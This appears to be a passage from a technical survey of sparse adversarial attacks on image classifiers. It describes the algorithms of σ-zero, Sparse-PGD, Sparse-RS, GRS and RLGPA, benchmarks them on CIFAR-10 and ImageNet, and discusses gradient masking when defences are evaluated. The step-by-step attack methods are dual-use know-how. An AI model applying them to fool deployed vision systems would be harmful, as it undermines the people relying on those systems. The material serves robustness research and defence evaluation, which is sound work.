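Every point on the reference curve comes from real perturbations, so the model fails on at least the plotted share of images at each k. An attack below the curve missed solutions that other attacks found. However, no single attack produced the curve in one run. AttackBench's ℓ0 reference combines six programs with 2,000 passes each, so an attack with 2,000 passes is compared with the best result from up to 12,000.

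Proving that no sparser perturbation exists requires a mathematical guarantee about the model, which the curve doesn't provide. Adding a new attack can only raise the reference, which lowers the scores of older attacks even though they haven't changed. If a third attack in the four-image example needed 5, 5, 5 and 200 entries, A's score would drop from 1 to 240/255, or 94%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a similar effect on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist sparse attacks. Three older attacks combined left 61.3% of images correctly classified, and adding the new attack reduced this to 56.3%.

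The variety of attacks in the pool matters as much as their number. AttackBench covers 102 implementations, but its ℓ0 reference uses only five different attacks. Scionis and colleagues use three gradient-based ℓ0 attacks, with many restarts and target classes. Their combination scored 98.2% against its own reference on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist sparse attacks. On what appears to be the same model, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that four gradient-based attacks left 75–78% of images correctly classified with a budget of 20 pixels, while random search left only 35%. A combination of gradient attacks can therefore nearly match its own reference and still miss many perturbations that another kind of search would find.

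## Which attacks do best when the ℓ0 budget is set in advance?

No attack is best at every budget and on every model. Among recent attacks built to change few entries or pixels, the best one depends on whether changes are counted by entry or by pixel, how the model was trained, and how long the attacks run. Most of the comparisons come from papers that introduce one of the attacks being compared, but other groups have since rerun some of these attacks.

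### σ-zero

The ℓ0 norm jumps from one whole number to the next, so it gives an optimiser no useful slope. In the σ-zero attack, Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth count,

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001 and pixel values from 0 to 1.

An entry much larger than 8 gray levels adds almost 1 to this sum, and a much smaller one adds almost 0. The perturbation (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3) has a smooth count of 1.32 and an exact ℓ0 norm of 5.

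For an image with d entries and margin m, the attack minimises

max(m, 0) + (1 if the label is still correct) + (smooth count)/d.

The last term is always below 1, so every misclassified image scores better than every correctly classified one. While the image is still classified correctly, the attack mainly lowers the margin. Once the label changes, only the smooth count has a nonzero gradient, so the attack reduces the number of nonzero entries in the perturbation. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner objective, which has the constant c, this objective has no weight to tune for each image.

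Like the smooth penalty in ATOS, this count leaves many tiny changes, so σ-zero deletes every entry below a threshold after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77 gray levels. It rises slightly whenever the current image fools the model and falls slightly otherwise. Later steps can make up for a deletion by enlarging the remaining entries or restoring deleted ones.

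Cinà and colleagues tested these parts by removing them one at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 entries, but without the deletion step it changed 3,070 of the 3,072. Adapting the threshold mattered much less, since fixing it left the median at 32 and lowered success within 50 entries only from 73.0% to 71.7%. The starting value also made little difference. On another network, values from 0 to 0.5 gave medians of 12 or 13 entries. They didn't test the attack without the smooth count, so it is unclear how much that adds.

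The next table gives the median number of changed entries for σ-zero and three other attacks that look for small perturbations. Each ran for 1,000 steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images or on 1,000 ImageNet images. Brendel–Bethge starts from an image that fools the model and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

| Model | EAD | Fast Minimum-Norm | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
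| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 768 | 34 | 22 | 20 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet transformer, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

Brendel–Bethge comes closest, but it took 232 seconds per image on the standard ImageNet model, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. Images that the model already got wrong count as zero, which lowers all the medians. On the standard ImageNet model, these are roughly a quarter of the images.

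Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with three attacks that receive k in advance: PGD₀, the random search Sparse-RS, and Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack that comes in two versions. The gradient attacks had 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS had 2,000. The table gives success rates over all test images, and each row uses the better version of Sparse-PGD.

| Model | k (entries) | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | σ-zero |
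|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, second of two models | 24 | 61.9% | 98.9% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 24 | 38.2% | 72.5% | 66.4% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 50 | 45.0% | 63.0% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 100 | not run | 89.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
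| ImageNet transformer, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 100 | not run | 45.9% | 66.3% | 78.8% |

σ-zero had the highest or joint highest success rate in 22 of the 26 comparisons in the paper's main tables. Part of its lead on colour images may come from the unit. Cinà and colleagues let attacks change each colour value separately, whereas the original Sparse-PGD selects whole pixels. On MNIST, where a pixel has only one value, the lead nearly disappears. At k = 24, σ-zero was 0.9 percentage points ahead of its best rival on one model and 0.8 points behind on the other.

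AttackBench also ranked σ-zero well ahead of other ℓ0 attacks, but the two papers share several authors.

### Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS

PGD₀ uses the size of a change to decide which pixels to keep, and resets all the others at every step. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, separate these two decisions. Their attack stores a colour change and a selection score for every pixel, including pixels it isn't currently using. Each step works as follows:

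1. Apply the stored colour changes in the k pixels with the highest scores, and leave every other pixel at its original value.
2. Run the classifier and calculate the gradient of its loss.
3. Move the stored colours by a quarter of the pixel range in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip them to valid values.
4. Raise the scores of pixels whose stored colour change would increase the loss, and lower the scores of the rest.
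5. If the same k pixels have stayed selected for three steps and the attack still fails, replace all the scores with random ones.

Step 1 enforces the pixel budget by projection, and the clipping in step 3 projects onto valid colours. Selection is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so step 4 replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve when calculating the score updates. An unselected pixel can build up its score over many iterations, which isn't possible in PGD₀.

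The two versions of the attack differ in step 3, where the "projected" version updates the colours of only the selected pixels and the "unprojected" version updates the colours of all pixels.

Storing colours and positions separately does not by itself strengthen the attack. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% of images correctly classified. Splitting the perturbation into these two parts weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding the random resets lowered it to 18.1%.

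Sparse-RS searches at random, without using gradients. It starts with k random pixels, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others and gives the new pixels random extreme colours. It keeps a swap only if the loss improves for the attacker, and it swaps fewer pixels at a time as the run goes on. Zhong and Liu combine it with both versions of Sparse-PGD in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack, or sAA. Each attack in the ensemble gets 10,000 steps, and later attacks run only on images that earlier ones failed to break.

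The table below gives their CIFAR-10 results on the whole test set for k = 20 pixels. Each figure is the share of images still correctly classified, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
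| ℓ2 | 89.8% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| ℓ1 | 80.7% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| PGD₀ | 90.0% | 61.1% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS on the models trained against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but does worse on those trained against ℓ∞ and sparse attacks. The last two rows matter most for testing a defence. The model trained against PGD₀ resists PGD₀ 61% of the time but Sparse-RS only 5% of the time, so testing it with PGD₀ alone would overstate its robustness. Training can make a model's gradients misleading without removing its weaknesses, a problem known as gradient masking. Sparse-RS is unaffected because it doesn't use gradients.

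The ranking also changes with the number of steps. On models not trained against Sparse-PGD, Zhong and Liu found Sparse-PGD far ahead when both attacks had fewer than about 1,000 steps, but Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000. Comparing the attacks at equal steps favours Sparse-PGD, because each of its steps takes more computation. In total running time on 1,000 images, however, each version of Sparse-PGD took 42 to 45 minutes and Sparse-RS took 59.

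### Checking every swap against the actual loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a limit on how wrong a gradient can be about a full-size pixel change. Suppose an attack changes one pixel by v, and the slope of the margin at that pixel is g. The gradient predicts a margin change of g·v. If λ limits how fast the slope can change as the pixel changes, the true result differs from this prediction by at most

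λ‖v‖²/2.

Turning a black pixel white changes each of its three colour channels by 1, so ‖v‖² = 3 and the error can be as large as 1.5λ. If each channel changes by only one gray level, the gradient's prediction shrinks by a factor of 255, but the error bound shrinks by a factor of about 65,000. A gradient that works well for a dense attack's tiny changes can therefore be useless for full-size pixel changes.

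The paper measured such failures on an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Partway through a search, it selected the 0.1% of unused pixels with the largest predicted benefit. Based on the gradient, adding one of these pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020.

Sparse-PGD keeps every update, whether or not it helped. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient only to suggest swaps:

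1. Estimate from the gradient how much each unused pixel would help and how much each changed pixel is contributing.
2. Draw some pixels to add and the same number to remove. A pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be added as an average one. The preference for removing pixels that contribute little is much stronger, with a factor of 55 for the same distance, because those estimates are often more reliable.
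3. Set each colour of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum, following the sign of the gradient.
4. Run the classifier and keep the swap only if the margin falls. Otherwise undo it, and don't propose those pixels again until a swap succeeds or the candidates run out.

A simplified calculation in the paper shows how much step 4 can matter. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack with a budget of 20 pixels needs 10 of the helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information, a search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help succeeds after about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every change reaches a successful set of pixels at most about once in 70 million steps.

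The next table gives the paper's results after 10,000 steps per attack, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 ImageNet images. The figures are again the share of images still classified correctly.

| Dataset and k (pixels) | Attack used in training | Better Sparse-PGD run | Sparse-RS | sAA | σ-zero | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 | ℓ∞ | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 23.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | ℓ2 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 6.4% |
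| CIFAR-10, 20 | Sparse-PGD | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 85.8% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, 50 | None | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, 50 | ℓ∞ (ResNet-50) | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 | ℓ∞ (transformer) | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% | 26.4% |

GRS beat the better of two Sparse-PGD runs in 17 of the 18 main settings, although one GRS run takes only as much computation as one Sparse-PGD run. The gain was 23 and 40 percentage points on the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, and at most 6 points elsewhere. Compared with the whole sAA ensemble, GRS was significantly stronger in eight settings, significantly weaker in one, and not significantly different in nine. It used less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

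Most of the benefit comes from rejecting bad swaps. When GRS accepted every swap on the first model in the table, the share of images still correctly classified rose from 4.6% to 26.1%, a worse result than Sparse-PGD's. The gradient's guidance matters less. In an earlier version of GRS, choosing pixels uniformly at random weakened the attack by 0.5 to 1.3 points on five CIFAR-10 settings, and choosing new colours at random weakened it by 0.9 to 2.5 points. GRS is new, and it seems no one has tested it independently yet.

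### Attacks that see only the label

Zhou and colleagues compared their label-only attack, RLGPA, with SparseEvo. Both attacks restore original values to an image that already fools the model, but SparseEvo uses an evolutionary search to choose which values to restore.

RLGPA restores entries in groups. A small neural network chooses the group size and whether to start with the smallest changes, the largest average changes, or entries whose restoration has worked before on the same image. The table shows how often untargeted attacks succeeded against a vision transformer on 200 ImageNet images.

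| Queries per image | Limit on changed entries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% (about 150) | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% (about 750) | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% (about 150) | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% (about 750) | 93.0% | 98.0% |

With 2,000 queries, RLGPA leads under the tight limit and SparseEvo leads under the loose one. With 5,000 queries, RLGPA leads under both. On a ResNet-50, RLGPA leads in all four conditions, so the ranking also depends on the model.

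In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RLGPA overtakes SparseEvo between 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Over that range, RLGPA's median number of changed entries falls from about 267 to 26, while SparseEvo's falls only from about 65 to 56.

RLGPA's neural network keeps learning from one image to the next, which may give it an advantage that the query limit doesn't capture. When Zhou and colleagues reset the network for every image, its success rate on CIFAR-10 when changing at most 1% of the entries fell from 59% to 21%. However, a fixed rule that always used the third ordering reached 57%. The attack's strength therefore doesn't depend on learning from earlier images, but a fair comparison should either use a fixed rule or let every attack learn from the same images.

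### Which rankings hold in other groups' tests?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reran Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on ten CIFAR-10 models that Zhong and Liu had also tested. With k = 20 pixels, the same attack won on each model as in Zhong and Liu's tests, and the sAA results differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Which attack wins depends on more than how the model was trained. Sparse-RS usually wins on models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but Sparse-PGD beat it at the main budgets on two transformers trained that way, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet.

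The stronger attack also depends on k. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that Sparse-RS left 20.0% of images correctly classified at 20 pixels, compared with 23.9% for Sparse-PGD. At 100 pixels the figures were 1.7% and 0.3%. Sparse-PGD also overtook Sparse-RS as k grew on the other three convolutional ImageNet models. On Cinà and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, Sparse-RS was ahead at 24 entries and Sparse-PGD at 50. Zhong and Liu suggest that a small k helps random search because there are fewer combinations to search. But on models trained against Sparse-PGD, it stays behind even at larger budgets. On one of them, it left 72% of images correctly classified at 30 pixels, compared with 19.5% for Sparse-RS.

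σ-zero's position depends heavily on the unit. Two of the papers tested it on the same ImageNet transformer. With a budget of 100 entries, σ-zero succeeded 12.5 percentage points more often than Sparse-PGD. With a budget of 50 pixels, it left 6.7 points more images correctly classified. The second test also used ten times as many steps, but the unit is the more likely cause, since σ-zero minimises entries rather than pixels. It can still do well under a pixel budget. On two ImageNet ResNet-50s trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it beat both Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD at 50 pixels.

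PGD₀ most consistently does worse than other attacks. It did worse than the better version of Sparse-PGD on every colour-image model where any of these papers compared the two. Zhou and colleagues, who developed neither PGD₀ nor σ-zero, found that on a standard CIFAR-10 model σ-zero needed to change a median of about 4 entries and PGD₀ about 21. Counting pixels instead of entries would not remove this gap, because 4 entries occupy at most 4 pixels and 21 entries occupy at least 7.
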